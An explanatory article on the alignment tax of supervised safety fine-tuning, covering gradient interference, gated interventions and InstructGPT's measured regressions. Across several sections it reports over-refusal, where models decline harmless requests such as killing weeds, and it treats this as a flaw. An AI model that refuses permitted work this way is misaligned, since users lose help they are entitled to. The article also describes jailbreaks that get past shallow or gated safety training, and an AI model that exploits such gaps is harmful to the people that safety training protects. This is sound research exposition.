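# The alignment tax of supervised safety fine-tuning, and interventions that act only on some inputs

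## What safety fine-tuning changes and what the alignment tax means

The alignment tax is the general ability that a language model loses when its developers make it safer. In safety fine-tuning, a common way to do this, developers train an existing model further on harmful requests paired with refusals or other safe answers. This training changes weights that the model uses for every request. A model trained to refuse to help with burglary may therefore get slightly worse at algebra, or start refusing people who have locked themselves out of their own house. Some researchers respond by limiting what training changes in the model. Others leave the model as it is and intervene only when a request looks harmful.

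### Weights, activations and the training loss

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It does this in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a vector usually a few thousand numbers long. The layer computes the token's next activation mainly by multiplying this vector by large matrices, whose entries are the model's weights. Activations vary with the input, while the weights are the same for all inputs and change only during training.

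Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the weights so that the model imitates example responses. For a request $x$ and an example response made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the response tokens before position $t$. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. The training program computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, moves all of them a short step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over many examples. The sum runs only over the example responses. It has no term for what happens to the model's answers elsewhere.

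In a typical training pair from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), the request is "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house", and the response apologises, declines to help with something illegal, and offers help with anything lawful. To make 2,000 such pairs, the team took questions from an existing collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers. They had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite each question as an instruction and answer it safely. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 of the pairs into 20,000 ordinary instructions and trained small open models on the mixture.

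Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. Bianchi and colleagues used a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d$, where $r$ is the rank of the addition. Bianchi and colleagues chose $r = 4$. With $d = 4{,}096$, $W$ then has nearly 17 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have about 33,000. The addition can change the matrix's output along at most four directions, but it applies to every input, so LoRA doesn't limit which requests the change affects.

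Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. It adds a vector $v$, scaled by a strength $\lambda$, to the activation $h$ at some layer, so that later layers receive $h + \lambda v$. To make a model refuse more, researchers commonly take $v$ to be the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. This vector approximates a refusal direction, a direction in activation space along which movement makes refusal more likely.

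### Where the term comes from

The term *alignment tax* is older than the experiments on refusal training. Wiktionary's earliest citation is an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano was discussing a possible tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and an AI that is competent, and he described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

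Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, brought the term "alignment tax" into experimental work on language models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits them with the first study of the tax. They measured the effects of a long prompt that set the model up as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and of context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if that prompt were present. The larger models showed no significant tax. That finding cannot be assumed to hold for SFT on refusals, which is a different intervention with different data.

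Early researchers cared about the tax because it affects incentives. If safer models do worse at useful work, developers and customers have a reason to prefer less safe ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, states, "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption."

Some writers include more than lost ability in the alignment tax. Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separates performance taxes from development taxes (researcher time, computing, payments to people who give feedback) and from delays in deployment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise includes implementation complexity in a technique's safety tax. Experiments on safety fine-tuning almost always concern performance, so the narrower meaning is the useful one for comparing them. The broader meaning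 matters for methods that preserve the model's ability but need extra components to run.

### The definition and its baseline

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the performance tax as a difference between two scores:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ the weights before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ the weights after it. A positive value means the score fell, and a negative value means it rose. Leike notes that alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores.

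The size of the alignment tax depends on which model is the baseline. A pretrained model is awkward to use because it has learned only to continue text, not to answer questions. Instruction tuning, which is SFT on ordinary requests and good answers, removes most of that awkwardness. In an invented example, a pretrained model scores 50 on a test, then 65 after instruction tuning and 62 after further safety training. The tax is −12 points (a gain) measured from the pretrained model, and 3 points measured from the instruction-tuned model. Both figures are correct, but only the second isolates the effect of the safety data. As an example of how much instruction training can change a model, Leike cites the finding that human raters preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the pretrained GPT-3 with 175 billion.

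Sun and colleagues define $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ as a pretrained model, but their experiments start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which their developers had already tuned to follow instructions and decline some requests. The tax they measure therefore comes from a further round of safety training, and is weak evidence of how large the tax from earlier rounds was.

Work on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, has mostly adopted the stricter baseline. In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models first on reasoning and then on safety. The reasoning stage made the models less safe, and the safety stage restored safety but lowered reasoning accuracy. They named that loss the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) expresses it as a formula that compares the finished model with the reasoning model just before safety training, so the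 figure excludes the effects of earlier stages.

The measured tax also depends on the choice of tests. An average over six benchmarks can stay level while the score on one of them falls, and a model can get much worse at a skill that none of the benchmarks cover. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, therefore treats the tax as a group of related trade-offs and notes that different studies measure different ones.

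Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, tries to define the tax without reference to any benchmark. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in activation space and each capability to another, and defines the tax rate for a capability as the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. The rate is 0 at a right angle, where training can add safety without affecting the capability. It rises to 0.25 at 60 degrees and to 1 when the directions coincide, where any movement along the safety direction moves the capability just as far. A developer could in principle use this definition to estimate the tax on each skill before training. Young presents it as a theory with testable predictions and treats earlier experiments as consistent with it, not as evidence for it.

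### Lost, hidden and refused

If a model scores lower on a mathematics test after safety training, it may have lost some of its ability to do mathematics because the new weights no longer support the computation. It may also have kept the ability but stopped showing it, which could happen in a reasoning model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model's output as a pair, the intermediate reasoning and the answer. If the safety examples contain short refusals with hardly any reasoning, the model may learn to shorten its reasoning in general, and then get problems wrong that it would have solved with longer reasoning. Huang and colleagues found that training on direct refusals reduced reasoning accuracy more than training on safety examples that included reasoning. This is consistent with the explanation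 but doesn't prove it, since the two sets of examples also differed in other ways.

When a model's accuracy falls after further training, the score alone doesn't show whether the model has lost an ability or still has it but fails to use it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) devised a test to distinguish the two in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on another 20,000 people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then briefly retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half, whose answers the retraining had not supplied. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%. Even at the end of training on the new people, the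 same procedure recovered 96%, which shows that almost all of the apparent forgetting was a failure to use knowledge the model still had.

The same team found something similar with refusals. Ten training examples that recast Llama-2-7B-Chat as a wholly obedient assistant lowered its safety score on a set of harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals raised it back to about 99%. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) shows that hidden knowledge can also return without any reminder. In its experiments, also on invented biographies, recall of one group of old facts collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on new facts alone, and then slowly declined as the knowledge was actually lost. A measured alignment tax may therefore include both hidden and lost knowledge, in proportions that can change with the length of training. Neither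 team measured how refusal training affects mathematics or coding, so how much of the tax on those skills is recoverable would need to be tested separately.

Over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, is a separate problem. A model that declines to answer "How can I kill weeds?", an example from Bianchi and colleagues, may have extensive knowledge of gardening and be able to express it, but it misjudges the request. Many benchmarks cannot detect over-refusal. The question-answering tests that Bianchi and colleagues ran compare the probabilities a model gives to a few fixed answers, so the model cannot refuse, and scores stayed level while refusals of harmless prompts increased. On a test where the model writes its own answer, a refusal counts as an error, so over-refusal looks like lost ability.

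These problems need different fixes. If a model has lost an ability, it needs to relearn it, or the training needs to change so that it doesn't damage the ability. If the ability is only hidden, a different prompt or a few examples may bring it back. A model that refuses too often needs to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately.

### Acting on some inputs only

A conditional intervention is a safety measure that changes the model's processing or output only for inputs that meet a test. Its general form is

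$$\text{output}(x) = \text{base}(x) + g(x) \times \text{change}(x)$$

The term $\text{base}(x)$ is what the unmodified model computes for the input $x$, and $\text{change}(x)$ is what the safety measure would add. The gate $g(x)$ sets how much of the change to apply, and can either switch between 0 and 1 or vary smoothly between them. The addition is literal when the formula describes an activation, but when it describes a finished answer, $g(x) = 1$ means that a refusal replaces the model's own reply.

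Fine-tuned weights fit the same formula only trivially, because the change is defined as whatever difference the new weights make and $g(x)$ equals 1 for every input. A fine-tuned model can still learn to treat a burglar and a gardener differently, and good training data encourages this. But this distinction is spread through the weights, so there is no separate part that an engineer could inspect, adjust or set to zero.

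With an explicit gate, an input for which $g(x) = 0$ gets exactly the answer that the unmodified model would have given, so the tax on that input is zero, however crude the change would have been. For an on-off gate, the average loss on harmless inputs is the false positive rate (the share of harmless inputs on which the gate wrongly acts) multiplied by the average loss on those inputs. For example, if a model answers 80% of harmless questions correctly and the gate wrongly blocks 2% of them regardless of difficulty, accuracy falls to 78.4%. The gate's failures to catch harmful requests reduce safety, because the unmodified model handles those requests with only the defences it already had.

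Engineers can put the gate in several places. It can check the activations at some layer and apply a steering vector only if they resemble those of harmful requests. It can switch on an adapter, a small trained addition such as the $BA$ of LoRA, for only some inputs. Or it can be a classifier outside the model that checks the request or the draft answer, then blocks it or sends it to a different model. Sun and colleagues object that external guards and steering always slow the model's responses and complicate the system. A score on a general test does not measure either effect.

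## How a change to shared weights reaches harmless inputs

How much safety training changes the answer to a harmless request, and whether it makes the answer worse, depends on how much the request relies on the same combinations of weights as the requests in the safety data. A short calculation gives the effect of a single training step.

### The effect of one training step

Let $L_{\text{safe}}$ be the loss on the safety examples and $L_{\text{gen}}$ the loss on a general task, such as writing out solutions to algebra problems. The gradient of a loss, written $g$, is a vector with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A safety training step moves the weights against the gradient of the safety loss:

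$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, is a small positive number. The general loss then changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{gen}} \approx \langle g_{\text{gen}}, \Delta\theta\rangle = -\eta\,\langle g_{\text{gen}}, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. If the inner product is positive, the safety step also lowers the general loss, and the model gets slightly better at algebra. If it is negative, the gradients conflict and the safety step makes the model slightly worse at algebra. If it is zero, the step has no first-order effect, and any remaining effect shrinks at least as fast as the square of the step size.

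Sun and colleagues call this mechanism gradient interference and list it as one of several sources of the alignment tax, along with the choice of data, badly specified objectives, optimiser settings and the sensitivity of benchmarks. In their results, safety SFT lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, such as those about format, from 67.28 to 57.12. It raised the model's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 22.90 to 24.58. The rise is weak evidence of mutual benefit, because GPQA questions have four options and both scores are close to what guessing would give.

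A model with two weights shows where the overlap comes from. Suppose its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and a higher output means a stronger tendency to refuse. A harmful request has the coordinates $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a harmless one $(1, 0)$. The first coordinate might record that the user is asking for instructions, and the second that the subject is dangerous. The quickest way to raise the output on the harmful request is to move the weights in the direction of its coordinates. A step of $(0.6, 0.8)$ raises that output by $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$. The same step raises the output on the harmless request by $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.6$, even though that request was never in the training data, because both requests have a positive first coordinate.

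A better step changes the weights by $(0, 1.25)$, which also raises the harmful output by 1 but leaves the harmless output unchanged. Gradient descent on the harmful request alone doesn't find this step, because $(0.6, 0.8)$ raises the harmful output by the same amount with a smaller change to the weights. If the training data also include the harmless request with a target of zero change, repeated steps converge on $(0, 1.25)$. Gradient projection methods compute a similar step directly.

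So shared weights make spill-over possible but not inevitable. Harmless examples in the data can prevent some of it, but only for requests that resemble them. For example, a third request at $(0.8, 0.6)$ is harmless but concerns a subject that sounds dangerous, such as killing weeds. The improved step still raises its output by 0.75.

### Measured overlap between prompts

In a real network, the counterpart of the product between two inputs is a matrix called the neural tangent kernel. It is

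$$K(x', x) = J(x')\,J(x)^{\top}$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the model's output scores for input $x$ with respect to every weight. In the two-weight model $J(x)$ is just $x$, and $K$ is the 0.6 of the example. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, estimated this kernel during safety fine-tuning on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. They compared 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that look harmful and 25 ordinary ones, considering only the first token of the response.

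The overlap between harmful prompts and those that only look harmful was high from the start and stayed roughly constant. By this measure, ordinary SFT did little to separate the two, so training on the first kept affecting the second. The researchers reported the size of the kernel, which doesn't show whether training made refusal more or less likely, so they also tracked the total probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B gave to a fixed set of refusals. In the early and middle stages of training, this probability reached about 10% for the prompt "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms." This is a single prompt in a small model, and Lu and colleagues found that overall response quality held up, but it shows that refusal can become more likely even on a subject unrelated to the safety data.

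Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, computed gradients for individual examples in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Harmful requests paired with refusals produced very similar gradients, with most of their total size in a few directions. Similar gradients add up over many examples, whereas varied ones partly cancel, so refusal examples can have an influence out of proportion to their number. The refusal gradients had little similarity to those of plainly harmless prompts, but more to those of harmless prompts that look risky.

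A harmless prompt can also move towards refusal without any outright conflict. For a harmless prompt $x$, Chen and colleagues define the model's preference for refusing as

$$m(x) = \log p(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log p(\text{helpful answer} \mid x)$$

Let $g_{\text{ref}}$ be the gradient that would train the model to refuse this prompt, $g_{\text{help}}$ the gradient that would train it to help, and $\bar g$ the combined gradient of the harmful examples. A step along $-\bar g$ changes the preference by approximately

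$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\langle g_{\text{ref}} - g_{\text{help}},\, \bar g\rangle$$

Refusal becomes more likely relative to the helpful answer whenever $\bar g$ has a larger inner product with $g_{\text{ref}}$ than with $g_{\text{help}}$, as the team measured on risky-looking prompts. Suppose the inner products are 0.5 with $g_{\text{ref}}$ and 0.1 with $g_{\text{help}}$. Both answers' log-probabilities rise, but the refusal's rises five times as fast. A developer who checked only the loss on helpful answers would see an improvement while the model moved closer to refusing.

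*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to a similar process. Harmful training requests contain innocent phrases as well as dangerous ones, and the model learns to associate both with refusal. The first coordinate in the two-weight example behaves like an innocent phrase.

These measurements concern refusals. The available evidence on conflict between safety and whole tasks comes from studies of the reverse problem, in which a developer trains a safe model on a new task and the model loses some of its safety. The inner product of two gradients is symmetric, so if the objectives conflict at a given set of weights, training on either one would harm the other. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports a negative inner product between the task and safety gradients in a large fraction of training steps. In *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) it stayed negative throughout,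 but a quarter of the task data was harmful, so a conflict with safety is unsurprising. Neither result shows how large the conflict is between refusals and, say, mathematics.

### Where the first-order estimate fails

The formula describes one small step, but safety training takes many. The gradients change between steps, so two objectives that start out unrelated may conflict later. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, analyse this drift in a safe model that a developer fine-tunes on a harmless task. They assume that safety depends mainly on a small set of directions in weight space, and that the task's gradient initially avoids them. If the loss surface curves in a way that couples the task to those directions, training starts to move the weights along them. The distance moved grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the damage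 to safety grows at least as fast as the fourth power. Early in training, doubling the time would multiply this lower bound on the damage by 16.

Their main proof assumes that the model starts at an optimum for the safety skill, and the same assumption has a consequence for general ability. At a minimum of the general loss, $g_{\text{gen}}$ is zero and the first-order term disappears. What remains is

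$$\Delta L_{\text{gen}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the general loss. At a minimum this quantity cannot be negative, so to this order any change to the weights either harms the task or leaves it alone. Real models are not exactly at a minimum for every task, but an ability that developers have trained thoroughly is probably closer to one than an ability they have neglected. For such an ability, a gradient conflict measured before safety training could badly underestimate the tax.

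An experiment in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) supports the idea that conflict explains only part of the damage, though it again tests how harmless training weakens safety. Researchers fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples, chosen either at random or because their gradients conflicted least with safety. In one model, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 83% with the random examples and to 54.2% with the low-conflict ones. Even with the low-conflict examples, the rate exceeded 52% in every model tested. Avoiding conflict reduced the damage considerably, and general drift in the weights caused the rest. Refusal may be more fragile than arithmetic, so these proportions may not apply to the alignment tax.

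### A weight change that acts mainly on unsafe inputs

In the two-weight example, a change could affect harmful requests without affecting a harmless one. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* that safety training can produce such a change.

They built an artificial language so that they could control exactly what counted as unsafe. Each input combined task tokens, which correspond to a verb such as "design", with text tokens, which correspond to an object such as "cycle" or "bomb". Only the combination made an input unsafe. They trained a model of about three million weights to carry out the tasks, then trained it to output a single "null" token on unsafe inputs and respond as before to safe ones. For this second step they used SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, and unlearning,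 which adds a term that pushes down the probability of the unsafe response.

Let $W$ be one of the model's matrices before safety training and $\Delta W$ the change that safety training makes to it. For an activation $a$, the new matrix produces $Wa + \Delta W a$. Any matrix can be broken down into a sum of simple parts, which gives

$$\Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot a)\,u_i$$

Each $v_i$ is an input direction, each $u_i$ an output direction, and $\sigma_i$ a strength. The change applies to every input, but if $a$ is at right angles to all the $v_i$, then $\Delta W a$ is zero and the matrix's output stays the same.

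Jain and colleagues found that activations from unsafe inputs overlapped strongly with the main $v_i$, while activations from safe inputs had almost no overlap. This resembles the step of $(0, 1.25)$ in the two-weight example and probably has the same cause, since their safety data included safe inputs with normal answers, and a weight change that disturbed those answers would have raised the loss.

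The null-space account concerns the output directions $u_i$, which lay mostly in the null space of $W^{\top}$. This space contains the output directions that $W$ cannot produce from any input. Unsafe activations therefore acquired a component that the old matrix could not have given them, and later layers could treat them differently. The high overlap means little by itself, because the matrix maps 192 numbers to 768. It cannot reach at least 576 of the 768 output dimensions, and even a random change would lie mostly in those. A more informative comparison is with ordinary instruction tuning, whose weight change had a much smaller share in the null space.

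As a result, safe and unsafe activations formed separate clusters. In one of the DPO models, a single direction came to account for about 62% of the variation among unsafe activations, compared with 12% among safe ones.

To test whether $\Delta W$ really caused the selective behaviour, the team scaled it up and down:

$$W_\alpha = W + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

The model has its old weights at $\alpha = 0$ and its new ones at $\alpha = 1$. If $\Delta W$ acts mainly on unsafe inputs, varying $\alpha$ should change the model's behaviour on those inputs and hardly affect the others. The team tried values up to 1.5. Raising $\alpha$ above 1 made the SFT model more resistant to jailbreaks (inputs written to get around safety training), while its accuracy on safe inputs stayed high. DPO and unlearning did not show the same improvement. At $\alpha = 1$, accuracy on safe inputs was between 98.6% and 99.9%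 for all three methods.

This is good evidence that safety training can confine its effects, but the conditions were favourable. The safe test inputs came from the same source as the safe training inputs, and training had to preserve performance on only a narrow set of tasks. A developer who fine-tunes a general-purpose model cannot include examples of everything the model does. Safety training also made the model's output more sensitive to small changes in safe inputs and less sensitive to changes in unsafe ones, which the near-perfect scores did not show.

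The team found similar clusters in Llama-2 and Llama-3, using short prompts that pair a verb with an object. In Llama-2, they also found that the weight change wrote mostly into the null space of the old weights. Meta had not released a version of Llama-2 with instruction tuning alone, so the team calculated the weight change by subtracting the pretrained weights from those of the chat model. That difference combines instruction tuning with safety training, so their effects can't be separated in the Llama results.

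In effect, $\Delta W$ contains a learned gate, which misses some harmful inputs. When Jain and colleagues mixed safe and unsafe text tokens, or used task tokens absent from the safety data, the SFT model carried out the unsafe task every time. The activations of successful attacks resembled those of safe inputs, so $\Delta W$ hardly acted on them.

### A change concentrated in the first tokens

Safety training may also change some parts of a response more than others. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a prewritten harmful answer. At each position in the answer, it used KL divergence to measure how much the two versions' next-token probabilities differed. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens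 and much less after that.

A second experiment suggests why such a small change is enough. The researchers started the pretrained models' answers with a few words of refusal, then let the models continue freely. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B, pretrained | Gemma-7B, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
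| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The pretrained models could already finish a refusal once it had begun, because refusals in ordinary text usually continue as refusals. Safety training only had to make the opening more likely. The SFT loss encourages this shortcut because the tokens after "I cannot" are already fairly probable and add little to the loss. Qi and colleagues add that people do not naturally write examples in which an assistant starts to help with something harmful and then stops, so SFT seldom trains the model to refuse after it has begun to comply.

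This suggests that much of the risk for harmless requests also lies in the opening of the response. A moderate rise in the probability of "I cannot" at the start can replace a whole answer with a refusal, while the probabilities halfway through an algebra solution may be nearly unchanged. The team measured divergence only on harmful requests, so this is an inference. Their comparison has the same weakness as the Llama comparison by Jain and colleagues, because the chat models had received instruction tuning as well as safety training.

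Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, likewise found that changes from safety training concentrate in early positions. How concentrated they are depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that presents the training examples in stages. At positions 20 to 100 of an unsafe response, the staged version suppressed the unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly. Qi and colleagues also extended the effect to later tokens by training on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Neither result shows whether extending the change to later tokens reduces general ability more, though it does alter more of the model's output.

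The model uses the changed weights on every input, but the change can still affect some inputs more than others. The difference depends on the harmless examples in the training data and on how closely a new request resembles the harmful examples.

### Young's geometric theory

The theory that Young proposes describes the tax through directions in activation space instead of gradients. Let $v$ be the safety direction and $c$ the direction of one capability, both of length 1. Safety training shifts activations by a vector $\delta$ whose length is at most a budget $B$. The gain in safety is $\Delta_S = v \cdot \delta$, and the change in capability is $\Delta_C = c \cdot \delta$. For several capabilities, the tax rate is

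$$\tau = \lVert P_C v \rVert^2$$

where $P_C$ projects a vector onto the space $C$ that the capability directions span. It is the squared length of the part of $v$ that lies in that space, and for a single capability it reduces to the squared cosine of the angle $\alpha$ between $v$ and $c$. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the scaling factor in the interpolation test.)

The best possible trade-off for one capability follows from splitting $v$ into two parts, one along $c$ with length $\cos\alpha$ and one at right angles to it with length $\sin\alpha$. If training changes the capability by $\Delta_C$, it has used that much of its budget along $c$, and at most $\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$ remains for the other direction. The largest available safety gain is then

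$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

At $\alpha = 0$, Young's formula reduces to $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$, so safety and capability rise together. Young instead describes this case as a linear and unavoidable trade-off, and writes that any safety gain requires capability loss when $\tau = 1$. The one-for-one trade-off occurs at $\alpha = 180°$, where $\Delta_S = -\Delta_C$. The tax rate $\tau$ is 1 in both cases because squaring the cosine removes its sign, so $\tau$ measures how strongly safety and capability are linked but not whether they conflict or benefit each other.

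The table works through the formula for a budget of $B = 1$.

| $v \cdot c$ | Tax rate $\tau$ | Capability change at the largest safety gain of 1 | Largest safety gain with no capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.81 | −0.9 | 0.436 |
| −0.3 | 0.09 | −0.3 | 0.954 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| +0.3 | 0.09 | +0.3 | 1 |

With $v \cdot c = -0.3$, moving along the safety direction gains 1 unit of safety and loses 0.3 of capability. A slightly different shift avoids the first-order capability loss and still gains $\sqrt{1 - 0.09} \approx 0.954$ of safety. In this theory, avoiding a moderate conflict therefore gives up little safety, and only a strong conflict, like the −0.9 in the first row, forces a large loss of safety or capability. But the formula describes the best available shift, and nothing in ordinary SFT selects that shift. With $v \cdot c = +0.3$, the tax rate is also 0.09, but capability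 improves. Young allows for this elsewhere, under the name "negative tax", so the mistake is in the interpretation of $\tau$ and doesn't affect the frontier formula.

The sign of the overlap matters for testing the theory. Young predicts that a developer could rank tasks by their tax rates before training and find the same ranking in the losses afterwards. A task with a positive overlap would spoil that ranking, since it would improve despite having a high tax rate. The loss from pushing straight along $v$ is also proportional to the cosine, 0.3 in the example, not its square. A fair test would use the signed value of $v \cdot c$.

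The theory also predicts how the tax changes with model size. Some overlap between safety and a capability arises only because a model must fit many features into a limited number of dimensions. If the directions are random, $m$ unrelated capabilities add about $m/d$ to the tax rate, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the activation vector. For 100 capabilities and $d = 4{,}096$, that is about 0.024, and it shrinks as models get wider. Overlap that comes from the task itself would remain at any size. Young gives the example of persuasive writing, which uses many of the same skills as manipulation.

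All of this assumes that safety and each capability correspond to straight directions at a single layer, and that the changes are small. It also represents the effect of training as one shift $\delta$, averaged over all inputs, although a real weight change shifts each input differently. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that this simplification could matter a great deal. If the shift is large for unsafe inputs and almost zero for safe ones, the model loses little performance on harmless tasks even when the safety and capability directions are exactly opposed.

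Young acknowledges that the earlier findings that fit the theory, such as larger losses on reasoning than on other abilities, would fit any theory with an adjustable angle equally well. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a set of stress tests for activation steering, provides some outside evidence. In one case study, two steering methods reduced general ability by different amounts, and the difference was consistent with how much each method overlapped with directions important to capability. That agrees with the basic idea, but it doesn't show that the same geometry predicts the effects of SFT.

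## The measured cost in instruction-following models

The early measurements of the alignment tax, from 2022 and 2023, mostly concern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the first model's weights so that its answers earn higher rewards. Safety SFT on refusals is a different kind of training, and a 2026 experiment measures its alignment tax directly. The older results come from models far weaker than today's, but they show which abilities tend to suffer, and one set measures the losses from SFT and reinforcement learning separately.

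### InstructGPT's regressions

OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3 in two main stages. It first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with good answers written by labellers. It then trained the resulting model on about 31,000 prompts with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives scores for GPT-3 and for the models from both stages. The table shows four tests on which the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, got worse. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a few-shot prompt also contains worked examples.

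| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | After SFT | After PPO | PPO plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension | zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| | few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic | zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| | few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
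| | few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a story's ending | zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| | few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

SFT alone lowered scores by about 4 points on few-shot SQuADv2 and about 5 each on translation and HellaSwag. Most losses were much larger after PPO, including 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. The PPO model started from a different supervised model than the one in the table, which OpenAI had trained with 10% pretraining text mixed in, so the difference between the SFT and PPO scores gives only a rough estimate of the effect of reinforcement learning. SFT also improved some scores. On QuAC, which asks a series of questions about a passage, it raised the few-shot score from 45.4 to 48.8, while the PPO model scored 36.0.

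The DROP scores are a good example of an ability being hidden rather than lost. Without worked examples in the prompt, SFT seemed to cut the score by more than 40%, but with a few, the same model scored slightly higher than GPT-3. The scoring rule may explain much of this. DROP measures how closely the words of an answer match a short reference such as "25 to 44", so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences loses marks even when it is right. The worked examples show it the expected form. They helped the PPO model less, and it still trailed GPT-3 by 7.5 points.

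OpenAI's repair was to keep training on ordinary text during reinforcement learning. It added a second term to the quantity that training maximises:

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

Here $J_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning objective, $D_{\text{pretrain}}$ is GPT-3's original training text, and $\gamma$ is a weight that OpenAI set to 27.8. The extra term adds a gradient for general ability at every step, which counteracts changes that make the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Harmless examples have the same effect in the two-weight example.

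The repair was partial, as the last column of the table shows. With few-shot prompts, the model matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and beat it on HellaSwag, but scored about 2 points lower on DROP and 3 lower on translation. With zero-shot prompts, it scored lower than GPT-3 on three of the four tests. The repair also doubled the training time. OpenAI tried the simpler alternative of strengthening the penalty on divergence from GPT-3's predictions, using its 1.3-billion-parameter model. Even at 100 times the default strength, the penalty didn't restore the lost scores, and it reduced the reward substantially.

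All of this alignment tax came from training InstructGPT to follow instructions and please labellers. OpenAI had not yet trained it to refuse harmful requests, and it usually complied with them. For example, it offered tips when a researcher asked how to steal from a grocery store.

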